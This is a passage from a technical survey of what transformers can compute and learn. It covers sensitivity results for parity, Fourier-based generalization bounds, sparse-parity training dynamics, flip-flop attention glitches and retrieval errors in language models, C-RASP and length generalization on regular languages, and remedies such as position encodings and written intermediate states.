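Average sensitivity can hide a lot of variation between strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the strings at which a function has sensitivity 0. Four-bit majority has six such strings, as the earlier table shows, while parity and the first-bit function have none at any length.

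They require a network to separate its two answers by a fixed margin, which rules out solutions with vanishing confidence. With a positive ε, Hahn's argument then applies in full, and no fixed network can compute any function that keeps depending on its input as strings grow. With ε = 0, Kövér and colleagues prove that if one draws the weights of a transformer at random, then with probability 1 it has at least

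n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 for all sufficiently large n, where D is the width and L the number of layers. The weight settings that compute parity at every length therefore have zero volume. This reflects a property of transformers and not simply a shortage of sensitive functions, since a completely random Boolean function has no string of sensitivity 0 about 37% of the time.

The theorem holds only for sufficiently large n. For 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives about n^27, which is more than the total number of strings of length n until n reaches about 208, so the theorem can't yet hold for such a network at length 100. The theorem also rules out the first bit and every sparse parity, including tasks that transformers learn at practical lengths.

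Kövér and colleagues trained transformers with randomly chosen sizes and learning rates on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every network trained on majority or the first bit learned its task perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The next table compares this outcome with the theoretical results.

| | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of one bit, bounded weights (Hahn) | low confidence | low confidence near ties | low confidence |
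| One layer of fixed size (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | impossible | possible | not ruled out |
| Random changes to the weights (Hahn and Rofin) | very fragile | no warning | no warning |
| Random weights, ε = 0 (Kövér and colleagues) | zero volume | not ruled out | zero volume |
| Trained networks, 100 bits (Kövér and colleagues) | failed | learned | learned |

The two results based on average sensitivity match what training achieves, while the other two also exclude the first bit. Average sensitivity therefore seems to be the better guide at practical lengths, though this comparison covers only three functions. The theorems of Hahn and Rofin and of Kövér and colleagues both assume position encodings of bounded size, so neither applies to the four-layer construction. A proof that parity is representable is consistent with a proof that its solutions are rare or fragile.

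### How well a flat solution generalizes

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, approach the same subject from the other side and try to guarantee good performance on new strings. They describe a function by the parities it contains. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, the parity of a set of positions is the product of their values, and every function of the bits is a unique weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for example, is

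½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree is the size of the largest product, here 3, and the sparsity ω is the number of products, here 4. The average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the size of its product, which here is ¼(1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5. Full parity on n bits is a single product of degree n.

Lintilhac and Shaikh construct a transformer for any function with at most n products and show that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to ω times the cube of the degree. They then bound the error on new strings by assuming that training finds a network that fits all its training data, with weights and sharpness no greater than those of their construction. The bound is small for low degrees and large for full parity. If the network writes out each running parity, every step has degree 2 and the bound is much smaller.

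Experiments support the assumption in the range tested. On strings of 20 bits with 8,192 training examples, the learned networks had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the construction's. The gap between training and test error also rose faster than linearly with degree. But Lintilhac and Shaikh could not get training to converge above degree 5, and full parity on these strings has degree 20.

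Because the bound is an upper limit on error, it can guarantee success, but a high value doesn't prove failure. The theory doesn't cover even the three-bit majority, which transformers learn easily, because that function has four products, more than the construction allows. The useful version of the bound also depends on a measured quantity. For one set of functions of degree 2, this version needs 8,192 training examples to be informative, while the purely mathematical version would need about two billion.

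### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Sparse parity has sensitivity k at every length n, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts no special fragility when k stays fixed as n grows. The difficulty is finding the k positions that determine the parity.

Identifying which positions a parity depends on takes little data. There are 91,390 ways to choose four positions out of 40, and each random example eliminates about half of the wrong choices, so 25 examples usually leave only the right one. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) similarly prove, in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, that the data a transformer with bounded weights needs to learn a function of a few positions grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their result covers the amount of data, not the training time.

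The search for the right positions is slow because a partly correct guess does not improve accuracy. If the label depends on four positions, a rule that uses only three of them predicts it no better than chance. One would therefore expect training to search at random until it finds all four.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that several kinds of neural network learn sparse parities, where the label is the parity of k of the n input bits. Training took about n^O(k) steps, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k. This is close to the best possible for any method that learns from approximate averages over the data. The loss stayed flat for most of the training and then dropped suddenly, but the weights moved toward the solution throughout.

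Suppose a single neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights, where n is odd, and passes on the sum if it is positive. Let the label y be the product of the inputs at k hidden positions, with k even. In the simplest version of the training rule, the average push on weight i is the average of y · x_i over the strings with a positive sum. If i is a hidden position, x_i cancels against its copy in y and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. Otherwise, y · x_i is a product of k + 1 inputs. The sign of the sum is more closely related to the shorter product, so the push on weights at hidden positions is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as strong as the push on the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

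With 101 inputs and four hidden positions, the average push is about 0.0004 on the weight for each hidden position and 0.000012 on each of the other weights. A single example pushes a weight by 1, −1 or 0, so it takes roughly three million examples before the signal on one hidden position is as large as the random noise. With six hidden positions, it takes about a thousand times as many. The signal exists from the first step, but the network can't predict the label until the weights for the hidden positions stand out from the rest.

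This suggests a way to see progress while the loss is flat. Barak and colleagues track the largest change in any single weight since the start of training,

‖w_t − w_0‖_∞,

which grows steadily long before the loss falls.

The amount of searching required may also help to reconcile two results on transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks learned a parity of four positions out of 40. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, sparse parities of five or more positions out of 100 gave much the same results as full parity. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions out of 100, some 800 times as many as there are to choose four out of 40, though the two studies also used different training data and starting weights.

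The account does not carry over directly to full parity, where k = n. Every position is relevant, so the gradient has no irrelevant positions to separate out, and there is only one set of positions to consider. Setting k = n in the step count gives n^O(n), which can exceed the number of possible strings, so the step count does not explain why full parity is hard. The network instead has to turn the count of 1s into an answer that changes every time the count goes up by one.

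The training curves for sparse and full parity can look alike, since the loss of Hahn and Rofin's networks also dropped suddenly on full parity. But the sharpness they measured rose only as the loss dropped, so it does not reveal earlier progress as the movement of the weights does for sparse parity.

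## Flip-flop memory and rare attention errors

A flip-flop's state is whatever the latest write stored, so a network can track it without counting. A single attention head can look up that write, but transformers trained on the task still make occasional mistakes. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* introduced the term "attention glitches" for such failures to retrieve the right item from the input.

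### One bit that matters

Every flip-flop string starts with a write and ends with a read. For example, the next bit after

write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read

must be 0. Flipping the first written bit or any ignored bit leaves the answer unchanged, while flipping the second written bit reverses it. With the instructions held fixed, the answer therefore has a sensitivity of 1 at every length, whereas the sensitivity of parity equals the length. Changing an instruction can matter too, since turning the last "ignore" into a "write" would make the answer 1. But the number of such positions depends on how far back the latest write is, not on the length of the string. The theory that explains why parity is hard therefore gives no reason to expect trouble here.

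Each string had 512 symbols, made up of 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. The instructions were drawn independently, with writes and reads equally likely, and the written and ignored bits were random. The networks were trained on one mixture of instructions and tested on three.

| Strings | Chance of "ignore" | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (also used for training) | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
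| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

### Perfect test scores and a long tail of errors

The main transformer had six layers, a width of 512 and 19 million parameters. It trained on 160,000 strings, and the researchers repeated the run 500 times with different random seeds. They also tried 64 combinations of depth, width and number of heads.

Apart from a few runs that had not converged, the networks made no errors on ordinary strings. But a perfect score on 26,508 reads does not rule out an error rate of about one in 9,000. Ordinary strings also hardly test long memory. The chance that the 100 instructions before a read are all "ignore" is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion, compared with 13% in sparse strings. The main network was trained on about four million reads, and almost certainly none of them followed 100 "ignore" instructions in a row.

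Most runs made errors on the sparse or dense strings. The error rate varied widely between seeds, and it rose and fell during a single run even while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed perfect. By contrast, a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either set in all 100 runs, after a twentieth of the training. The researchers acknowledge that it might fail on extremely long gaps. Some recurrent networks do worse. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that state-space models can represent the flip-flop at any length, but in *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) a trained one-layer Mamba-2 reached only 96.25% accuracy on unfamiliar strings, and a two-layer one reached 99.05%.

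A transformer's position encoding affects which strings cause errors. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers on the same task and measured the percentage of strings on which every read was correct.

| Position encoding | Ordinary | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Rotary | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
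| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without position encodings, the network could pick out a write among many ignored bits but could not tell which of many writes came last. With rotary encodings, it had the opposite problem. Very small networks do worse still. In *PaTH Attention* (2025), a one-layer rotary transformer of width 64 got 6.9% of ordinary reads and 40.3% of sparse reads wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

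### Dilution

*Exposing Attention Glitches* proposes two main mechanisms for these errors. The first is attention dilution, which rests on the same limit as Hahn's argument about parity. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no position in a sequence of length T can have a weight above

e^δ / (e^δ + T − 1),

which falls towards zero as T grows unless δ grows too.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap averaged 5.7. With that gap, a single token could get only 7% of the weight even if all the others had the lowest score. The widest gap, 14.8, would allow 99.8%. At this length, dilution therefore limits typical heads but not necessarily those with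 the widest gaps.

Dilution doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If a head reads nothing from ignored bits, adding more of them weakens the signal from the write without changing the bit it represents, and layer normalization can restore the signal's strength. Older writes are more harmful because they add their own bits to the head's output.

### When position and content compete

The second mechanism is that a head can give its highest score to the wrong position. To find the latest write, it has to score writes above other instructions and recent writes above older ones. Suppose it gives an instruction d steps before the read a score of 10 − rd if it is a write and −rd if it is an "ignore", where r is the amount the score drops with each step back.

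In the dense string "write 1, write 1, write 1, write 0, read", the four writes score 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 when r = 0.5. The latest write gets only 45.5% of the weight, less than the three older writes combined, so the head puts more weight on the wrong answer, 1. Raising r to 1 fixes this string. But in a sparse string, where a single write is followed by 19 "ignore" instructions and a read, the write scores −10 with r = 1, while the nearest "ignore" scores −1.

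| Preference for recent positions, r | Weight on the latest write, dense string | Weight on the only write, sparse string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 39% |
| 1 | 64% | less than 0.01% |

For the latest write to outweigh any number of older ones, r must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. But with r = 0.7, the nearest "ignore" scores higher than any write more than 15 steps back. A larger bonus for writes would extend this range, but no fixed bonus is enough for every length. A real network has several heads and layers, so it can avoid some of these conflicts.

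Opper and colleagues designed TRA to remove the conflict. It first discards every position whose content score is zero or negative, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. In the sparse example, the write would be one step back no matter how many "ignore" instructions followed it. The perfect scores in the table support this explanation, at least for small networks.

*Exposing Attention Glitches* also proves a related result for a one-layer network that encodes position i as i/C, where C is a large constant, and attends only to the highest-scoring position. The attention score from position i to position j includes the term κij/C², where κ depends on the learned weights. If κ is positive, the last "ignore" outscores the write when a single write is followed by a long enough run of "ignore" instructions. If κ is negative, a second write near the end of a long enough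 sequence scores lower than the first. The network can therefore be right at every length only if κ is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve. Other position encodings need not have this problem.

A one-layer network trained on sequences of length 500 showed a similar drift. Its test sequence had a write, 32 steps that left the state unchanged, another write, and 800 more steps that left the state unchanged. Attention stayed on the latest write at first but had moved to recent, irrelevant steps by the end.

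### Attempts to remove the errors

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in all. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data helped most. When the data was equal parts original, sparse and dense strings, 6 of 25 runs made no errors on about 700,000 sparse and dense reads. Adding such strings requires knowing in advance which rare cases will matter.

Training three or ten times as long on ordinary strings reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Larger networks were not consistently better. Among the regularization methods, heavy dropout on the embeddings reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold, while position encodings that stay fixed during training helped most on dense strings.

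Attention sharpening penalizes heads during training for spreading their weight widely. One such penalty is the entropy −Σ_j α_{tj} log α_{tj}, which is zero when all the weight is on one position and highest when it is evenly spread. Sharpening cut errors about tenfold, but some sharpened heads concentrated their weight on the wrong write, such as the first in the string. Causal attention may encourage this, because early positions are available to all later ones and so come up more often in training. No setting reliably eliminated errors on both sparse and dense strings, though training directly on such strings came closest.

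Sharpening attention after training has a similar limit. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights whenever they were too spread out raised accuracy only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384.

Other methods change the softmax itself. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s log n, where s is a learned constant, much as Chiang and Cholak did for the first-bit task. If the right item's original score exceeds every other score by more than 1/s, its weight stays near 1 as n grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. Both methods counter dilution, but neither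 helps when the wrong item has the highest score.

### A possible cause of mistakes in language models

*Exposing Attention Glitches* suggests that such errors cause some of the "closed-domain hallucinations" in large language models, which are answers that contradict the text the model was given. If so, the model should often still contain the right information when it answers wrongly, and redirecting its attention should correct the answer. Ordinary tests would also miss many of these errors, and larger models might still make them.

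The original evidence for the hypothesis was thin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes when adding long numbers, where a carry may have to pass through many digits, but the researchers had cherry-picked these examples. They also gave five models of up to 20 billion parameters a story in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and accuracy fell as the story got longer. Neither test examined attention, and the researchers left the hypothesis open.

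Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested the first two predictions more directly by asking models for the current value of something that the text had changed several times. In one experiment, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable, though the model was almost perfect on equally long texts without changes. In a separate set of dialogues, a linear probe on the final layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% even when the model answered with an old one. The old values' share of attention relative to the current value's was 19.4 percentage points higher on these failures than on correct answers.

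The calculation is the same as for the dense string above. If the current value scores 2 higher than each old value, it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as any one of them, but eight old values together get more weight than it does.

Guo and colleagues then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors without breaking any correct answers. This is good evidence that attention affects which value the model outputs, but the method relied on a program to identify the current value in advance. A simpler version corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

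The errors don't always favour the same values. In Guo and colleagues' overwriting task, models that erred mostly returned recently overwritten values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) used a different task and found that the earliest values were wrongly returned most often. In all 39 models tested, earlier information disrupted memory of later information more than the reverse. A single bias toward recent or early positions cannot explain both results.

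Several studies tried to separate the effect of length from that of competing information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that more overwritten values reduced accuracy even when input length stayed constant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured attention in pretrained models trial by trial and attributed most of the loss in long retrieval tasks to competing statements. These results suggest that irrelevant filler matters less than plausible alternatives. However, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studied retrieval from very many documents, at a scale of a million tokens, and attributed failures to find the right one to dilution.

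Some losses on long inputs have causes other than dilution or competition. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to all tokens except the evidence and the question, but kept the distance between the two. Accuracy still fell substantially as that distance grew. One possible cause is the position encoding. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) reports that the slowly rotating parts of a rotary encoding change the attention score too little to tell neighbouring positions apart.

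More recent models handle simple overwriting better. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when 256 old values came before the current one, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of them. But on logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. Each move depended on earlier ones, so these models may have failed to compose the updates, even if they retrieved each one correctly.

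## Which automata transformers still track on longer inputs

A network generalizes in length if it stays correct on sequences longer than any in its training data. The flip-flop tests instead changed the mixture of instructions and kept the length the same. Liu and colleagues tested transformers on parity with longer sequences and with shifted symbol frequencies, and the transformers failed both tests.

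### A count outside the trained range

The transformers learned to give the running parity of strings of 40 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. On 40-bit strings where the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%, their accuracy fell as this probability moved away from one half. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits, while an LSTM stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

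Liu and colleagues base their explanation on their one-layer construction for parity, in which attention adds up the bits and the MLP looks up whether the total is odd. If a trained network does something similar, its MLP has learned answers only for the totals that came up in training. Only about one in 900 training strings contains 30 or more 1s, whereas a 60-bit string contains 30 on average. Counting would then be a shortcut in both senses. It is an exact method for parity, but a network that has learned it for only some totals relies on a cue that fails for others.

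To check this, Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of 1s in the string, averaged over 25 runs. As predicted, accuracy fell as the count moved away from its usual value, but it fell further for low counts than for high ones. A missing table entry can't explain that difference, since every training string passes through the low counts near its start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network ties the count to the position. Two 1s are common after four bits, but fewer than one training string in a billion has so few after 40. Adding random shifts to the position numbers during training made the network much more accurate on low counts.

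The plot supports the idea of an internal count but doesn't identify one inside the network. Other features of the strings might explain the result, since strings with very few 1s also have unusually long runs of 0s, for example. Unfamiliar position numbers don't fully explain the failure on longer strings. Random shifts exposed the network to the later position numbers in training, which improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect. Removing the position encodings had a similar effect.

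### Programs that count and compare

A network can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s without storing an answer for each possible count, because it only has to compare the two counts, and the same comparison works at any length. C-RASP, the small programming language that models transformers, has only operations of this kind. At each position, a program can test the current symbol, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. The result of a comparison can be the condition for another count, but no operation tests whether a count is odd.

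For example, a program can check that brackets match and never nest more than two deep. At every position, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, then it counts the positions where the difference is below 0 or above 2. It accepts the string if there are no such positions and the final difference is 0. For `())()(`, the differences are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0. The final difference is 0, but the program rejects the string because two of the earlier ones are below 0.

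In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have simple programs in a related language, RASP-L. RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no such program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used C-RASP to make the conjecture precise and proved part of it.

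Their theorem describes an idealized learner. For each n, the learner considers the transformers that have room for n tokens and give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and it chooses one that is almost as simple as possible. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. If some C-RASP program computes the target, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs of up to n tokens.

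The proof works because a single program bounds the complexity needed at every length. Only finitely many algorithms fall within that bound, and each wrong one fails on some string. Once the training strings are long enough to include a failure for each wrong algorithm, only correct ones are left.

Real training, by contrast, uses a sample of the strings, may not fit the sample perfectly, and does not minimize this measure of complexity. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large n must be, and it does not prove that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP. The evidence for that half of the conjecture is experimental.

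Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. They used lengths up to 100 to choose the settings, so only lengths 101 to 150 were a held-out test. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs, but failed on the other four, for which they had proved that no such program exists.

These programs could also use limited information about positions, such as whether a position is even or which symbol came just before. Recognizing strings of a's with even length, for example, requires the parity of the position. But even with this information, no such program can compute the parity of a bit string or solve a simple version of the flip-flop, in which the program must report the last symbol that wasn't a "keep".

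### An exact test for finite automata

Finding a program for each language by hand is slow, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test that decides, for any finite automaton, whether C-RASP without position information can track it. The test runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

One version of the test examines the automaton's loops. If a run can leave a set of states but never return, a program can check whether it has left yet. Sets of states that can all reach one another are harder, because a run can move among them forever. A count is useful there only if it stays within fixed limits, since a count that keeps growing eventually passes every constant in the program and the comparisons stop changing. The symbols' contributions to the count must therefore add up to zero around every loop.

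The test searches for counts with this property, then uses their values as conditions in new counts. It repeats this until the counts distinguish all the states from one another or no new counts remain.

The flip-flop fails. Writing 1 when the state is already 1 is a one-step loop, so "write 1" must contribute zero. The same is true of "write 0" and "keep", so no bounded count ever changes. Every group with more than one element fails for a similar reason. Repeating any update enough times returns the state to where it began, as two toggles or three rotations do. The repetitions must contribute zero in total, and since they all contribute the same amount, each contributes zero.

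This excludes both kinds of building block in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. Yang and colleagues replace them with automata that check one type of bracket up to a fixed nesting depth. They prove that cascades of these automata cover exactly the finite automata that C-RASP can track. C-RASP can therefore track all r-trivial automata and some, but not all, of the other aperiodic ones.

A small change in the rules can therefore change whether an automaton passes the test. The corridor fails because a step into a wall has no effect, which makes it a loop of one step, so "left" and "right" both have to contribute zero. A bracket checker also moves up and down between two limits, but a step beyond a limit is an error that ends the run. It passes because opening brackets can count as +1 and closing ones as −1.

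### Two languages that look alike

Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with the languages `(ab+aabb)*` and `(ab+bbaa)*`. A string in the first language consists of any number of `ab` and `aabb` blocks in any order, and the second language uses `ab` and `bbaa` blocks in the same way. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalized to longer strings in the second language but not in the first.

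In both languages, the difference between the number of a's and the number of b's stays bounded, because every complete block has equal numbers of each. The table shows this difference at each stage of a block.

| Language | Letters since the last complete block | a's minus b's | Letters allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(ab+aabb)*` | none | 0 | a |
| | a | 1 | a or b |
| | aa | 2 | b |
| | aab | 1 | b |
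| `(ab+bbaa)*` | none | 0 | a or b |
| | a | 1 | b |
| | b | −1 | b |
| | bb | −2 | a |
| | bba | −1 | a |

In each language, two stages have the same difference. In `(ab+bbaa)*` these are `b` and `bba`, and a second count separates them. This count is the number of b's that brought the difference to −1 minus the number that brought it to −2. Each `bbaa` block has one of each and `ab` has neither, so the second count is 1 after `b` and 0 at every other stage. Together, the two counts identify all five stages. They can also be used to detect errors, because the first letter that breaks the pattern always produces a pair of values that no valid stage has. After `ba`, for example, the difference is 0 but the second count is 1.

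In `(ab+aabb)*`, the stages with equal differences are `a` and `aab`, and no bounded second count can separate them. For a second count to stay bounded, the amounts its letters contribute must add up to zero over `ab` and over `aabb`. The first and last letters of `aabb` bring the difference to 1 and 0, just as the two letters of `ab` do, so they contribute the same amounts and also add up to zero. The two middle letters of `aabb` must therefore cancel as well. Only these letters lie between `a` and `aab`, so the count has the same value at both stages.

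The first language contains a hidden flip-flop. From either of the two stages, `ba` leads to stage a and `baab` leads to stage aab. These strings act as two write instructions, and the current stage depends on which came last.

A language can contain no flip-flop and no group and still fail the test, as `(ab+bba)*` does. If the values of a and b cancel in `ab`, then `bba` has one b left over, so both blocks add up to zero only if both letters have the value zero.

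### 125 languages at ten times the training length

Yang and colleagues compared the test's results with the performance of trained transformers on 125 regular languages, some from earlier studies and most generated systematically. For each language, they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and used 80% of them for training. The transformers had to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. They were evaluated on strings of up to 500 symbols.

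Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP but collapsed on the others, usually soon after length 50. Ten times as much data for 100 of the languages did not change this. The same division appeared for another 50 languages with deeper nesting, where the training strings had up to 200 symbols.

Yang and colleagues tried many network sizes and learning rates. Among the settings that were perfect at the training lengths, they kept the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then trained new networks with that setting from up to 1,000 sets of random weights, until five were perfect on test strings of the training lengths, and reported the best of the five. This selection makes the failures more convincing, since even the best networks failed, but the successes show only that some run can generalize, not that a typical one does. Averages over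 the five networks show the same division between successes and failures, but they also leave out every run that was not perfect at the training lengths.

The set-up also differs from that of language models. The networks were small, with at most 12 layers and a width of 256, and they had a label for every state. They had no position encodings, and a separator between symbols prevented them from reading the latest symbol directly. These choices suit Yang and colleagues' question, because they wanted the state to survive the insertion of irrelevant symbols. But with position encodings, transformers would track a different set of automata on longer inputs, as Huang and colleagues' programs show. Neither theory covers the rotary encodings that many language models use.

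Position encodings can also make a transformer fail on longer inputs even when counting alone would solve the task. Liu and colleagues' transformers, which normally used fixed sinusoidal encodings, failed on longer strings of nested brackets too. A C-RASP program can track such brackets by keeping a separate bounded count for each bracket type at each depth. As with parity, changing the position encodings improved the results. Huang and colleagues gave every training input a random offset, which may be one reason their networks did better.

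The type of task may also matter. In 2025, Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell reported that transformers consistently failed to generalize on languages outside the r-trivial class. Yang and colleagues point out that this study included only three languages that are in C-RASP but not r-trivial, and that its transformers had to classify whole strings as valid or invalid.

Yang and colleagues prove which regular languages are in C-RASP. They describe this as a complete characterization of the regular languages on which transformers generalize to longer inputs, but the link between C-RASP and transformers is proven in only one direction, and only for an idealized learner. The evidence for the other direction is a strong experimental pattern.

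### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't give the required length, which limits its use. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, bounded this length for the simplest programs. If a one-layer C-RASP program has precision T, meaning roughly that its constants are no larger than T, strings of length on the order of T² are enough to identify it. For a class of two-layer programs with K heads, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

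Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no such formula exists for two-layer programs in general. For every program size, there is a finite length such that any two programs of that size that define different languages disagree on some string no longer than it. But this length grows with program size faster than any computable function.

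The proof converts any system of equations in whole numbers into a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different letters solve the system. For example, the smallest solution of x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ with all four numbers positive is 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481, so the shortest string that the corresponding program accepts has more than 1.1 million letters. On shorter strings, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. If a computable length bound existed, a computer could decide whether any system has a solution by checking all strings up to that length, but mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide this.

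The situation is better in principle for transformers with fixed precision throughout. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that strings of length exponential in the size of the program are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

These are worst cases over all programs, and finite automata are much easier to tell apart. Two automata with at most n states each that define different languages disagree on some string shorter than 2n, so a learner that considered only automata of that size would need only short strings. But a transformer can also represent programs with unbounded counts, and such a program might agree with the automaton on every training string and disagree on much longer ones. The result on bounds therefore allows for cases where generalization requires long training strings, but it doesn't imply that they are common. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on regular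 languages, a training length of 50 was usually enough.

### Why depth draws a different line

The theory of transformer depth separates solvable automata from non-solvable ones. Length generalization is more limited, because transformers still track only some of the aperiodic automata, a subset of the solvable ones, on longer inputs.

| Automaton | Trackable at fixed depth | In C-RASP without positions |
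|---|---|---|
| Brackets of bounded depth, `(ab+bbaa)*` | yes | yes |
| Flip-flop, corridor, `(ab+aabb)*` | yes | no |
| Parity, S_3, S_4 | yes | no |
| A_5, S_5 | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | no |

The lines differ because they concern different questions. Liu and colleagues' fixed-depth constructions can use a new network for each length, with a longer table of remainders or larger attention weights. Training on 50 symbols doesn't push a network to store an answer for a total of 80, or to make its weights larger than 50 symbols require. Similarly, a scan needs only six rounds for 50 updates, so nothing in the training data rewards a seventh. This may also partly explain why the permutation networks lose accuracy soon after their training length.

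The idealized transformers that handle every solvable monoid with a single network do not close the gap, because their precision has to grow with the input. C-RASP, with its mostly fixed precision, can't carry an arbitrarily large exact count forward and find its remainder. The idealized learner also counts precision toward a network's complexity, so if precision has to keep growing, the simplest network that fits strings of up to 50 symbols may not be the one that works at 500.

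## Written steps, recurrence and other remedies

Researchers have tried to fix failures on inputs longer than those in training by changing how positions are numbered, what the network writes before it answers, how many times it applies its layers, or what state it carries from one token to the next. Nearly all of these remedies work at the training lengths, so the useful measure is how far beyond those lengths they still work.

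### Renumbering the positions

A network trained on inputs of 40 tokens gets no training on position 41. Researchers can reduce this problem by shifting the position numbers at random during training, drawing them from a much larger range, or leaving out position encodings.

Removing position encodings can greatly improve a recurrent transformer's accuracy on sequences somewhat longer than those it was trained on. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to give the final arrangement of five objects after 2 to 10 swaps. Each swap was a single token, and the transformers applied one shared layer once per swap. With standard sinusoidal position encodings, they got 18.0% of the arrangements right after 11 to 19 swaps. Without position encodings, they got 90.6% right, but only 4.6% after 20 to 40 swaps. An ordinary seven-layer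 transformer without position encodings, which used about as much computation, got 28.1% right after 11 to 19 swaps and 0% after 20 to 40.

Leaving out the encodings can also remove information the network needs. When each swap was a short sentence of several tokens, the looped transformer without encodings did not even learn the training lengths. Jung and colleagues also tried numbering the swaps 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, so that no new number ever appears. With a shared block of six layers, this raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3% to 27.3%, but repeating the numbers 1 to 5 instead lowered it to 2.9%.

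None of these changes teaches a network to handle counts it never saw in training. A network that learned parity by counting the 1s in 40-bit strings still can't classify a count of 50, however familiar the position numbers are. The changes also don't give a fixed-depth transformer the extra rounds that a scan needs for longer sequences. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer of fixed depth with position numbers multiplied by a random factor of up to 8. After training on up to 16 moves of five objects, the model located an object correctly 23% of the time at 48 moves, compared with 20% for guessing.

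### Writing out each state

When a transformer writes out each state in a chain of thought, it needs only the previous state, s_{t−1}, and the update a_t to compute the next state, s_t. Attention can fetch the update and an MLP can look up the result, so each step needs very few layers. The network runs once per update, so with 100 permutations and 12 layers, the chain of dependent operations can be 1,200 layers long instead of 12.

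Writing out each state also removes small errors, because the network must output one definite state and the next step can start from that exact token. For parity, each written bit depends on only two others, the previous answer and the next input bit, so the high sensitivity of full parity no longer matters.

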